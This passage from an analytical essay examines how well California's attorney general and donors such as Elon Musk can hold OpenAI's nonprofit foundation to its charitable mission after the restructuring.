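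The agreement gives the attorney general time to prepare a lawsuit, but no right to veto the change. It also does not require notice before the release of a model. If the attorney general learned from the news that the safety committee had approved a dangerous model, he or she would have to show that the committee's members had failed in their duties, and by then millions of people might be using the model.

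Attorneys general don't keep the money they save for the public, so they could be lax too. They have more reason to pay attention to OpenAI than to most charities, because a case against it would make national headlines. According to Bracy, California's attorney general confirmed in response to a records request that an investigation of OpenAI was under way. Jennings said after the restructuring that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

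Hershey shows that an attorney general may also serve voters who aren't the charity's beneficiaries. California's agreement with OpenAI begins with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and the company's growth in the state. It also requires 21 days' notice before OpenAI moves its headquarters out of California, the same as for a change in its mission. California has good reasons to want a large employer to stay, but OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, most of whom can't vote for California's attorney general. If a delay threatened thousands of Californian jobs, the attorney general would face pressure to protect those jobs as well as the mission.

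Donors, whom Fama and Jensen relied on for discipline, can put little pressure on the Foundation by threatening to stop giving. It has $167 billion, so losing every donor would hardly affect it.

A donor can also try suing. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued over its turn towards profit. In May 2026 the court dismissed the suit because he had brought it too late, without ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. An appeal could still revive the case.

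The result shows how hard it is to rely on donors. A nonprofit can change gradually over many years, so a donor who sues early may have little to complain about, while one who waits to see where the changes lead may miss the deadline to sue. Most donors also have no financial reason to spend millions of dollars on lawyers to protect the public. Musk could afford it, but he runs a competing AI company that would benefit if OpenAI lost. His complaint could still be valid, and a rival may well be the only private party willing to pay for such a case. But because he is a rival, he might accept a settlement that hurt OpenAI without helping the public, so a court or an attorney general would have to watch him as well.
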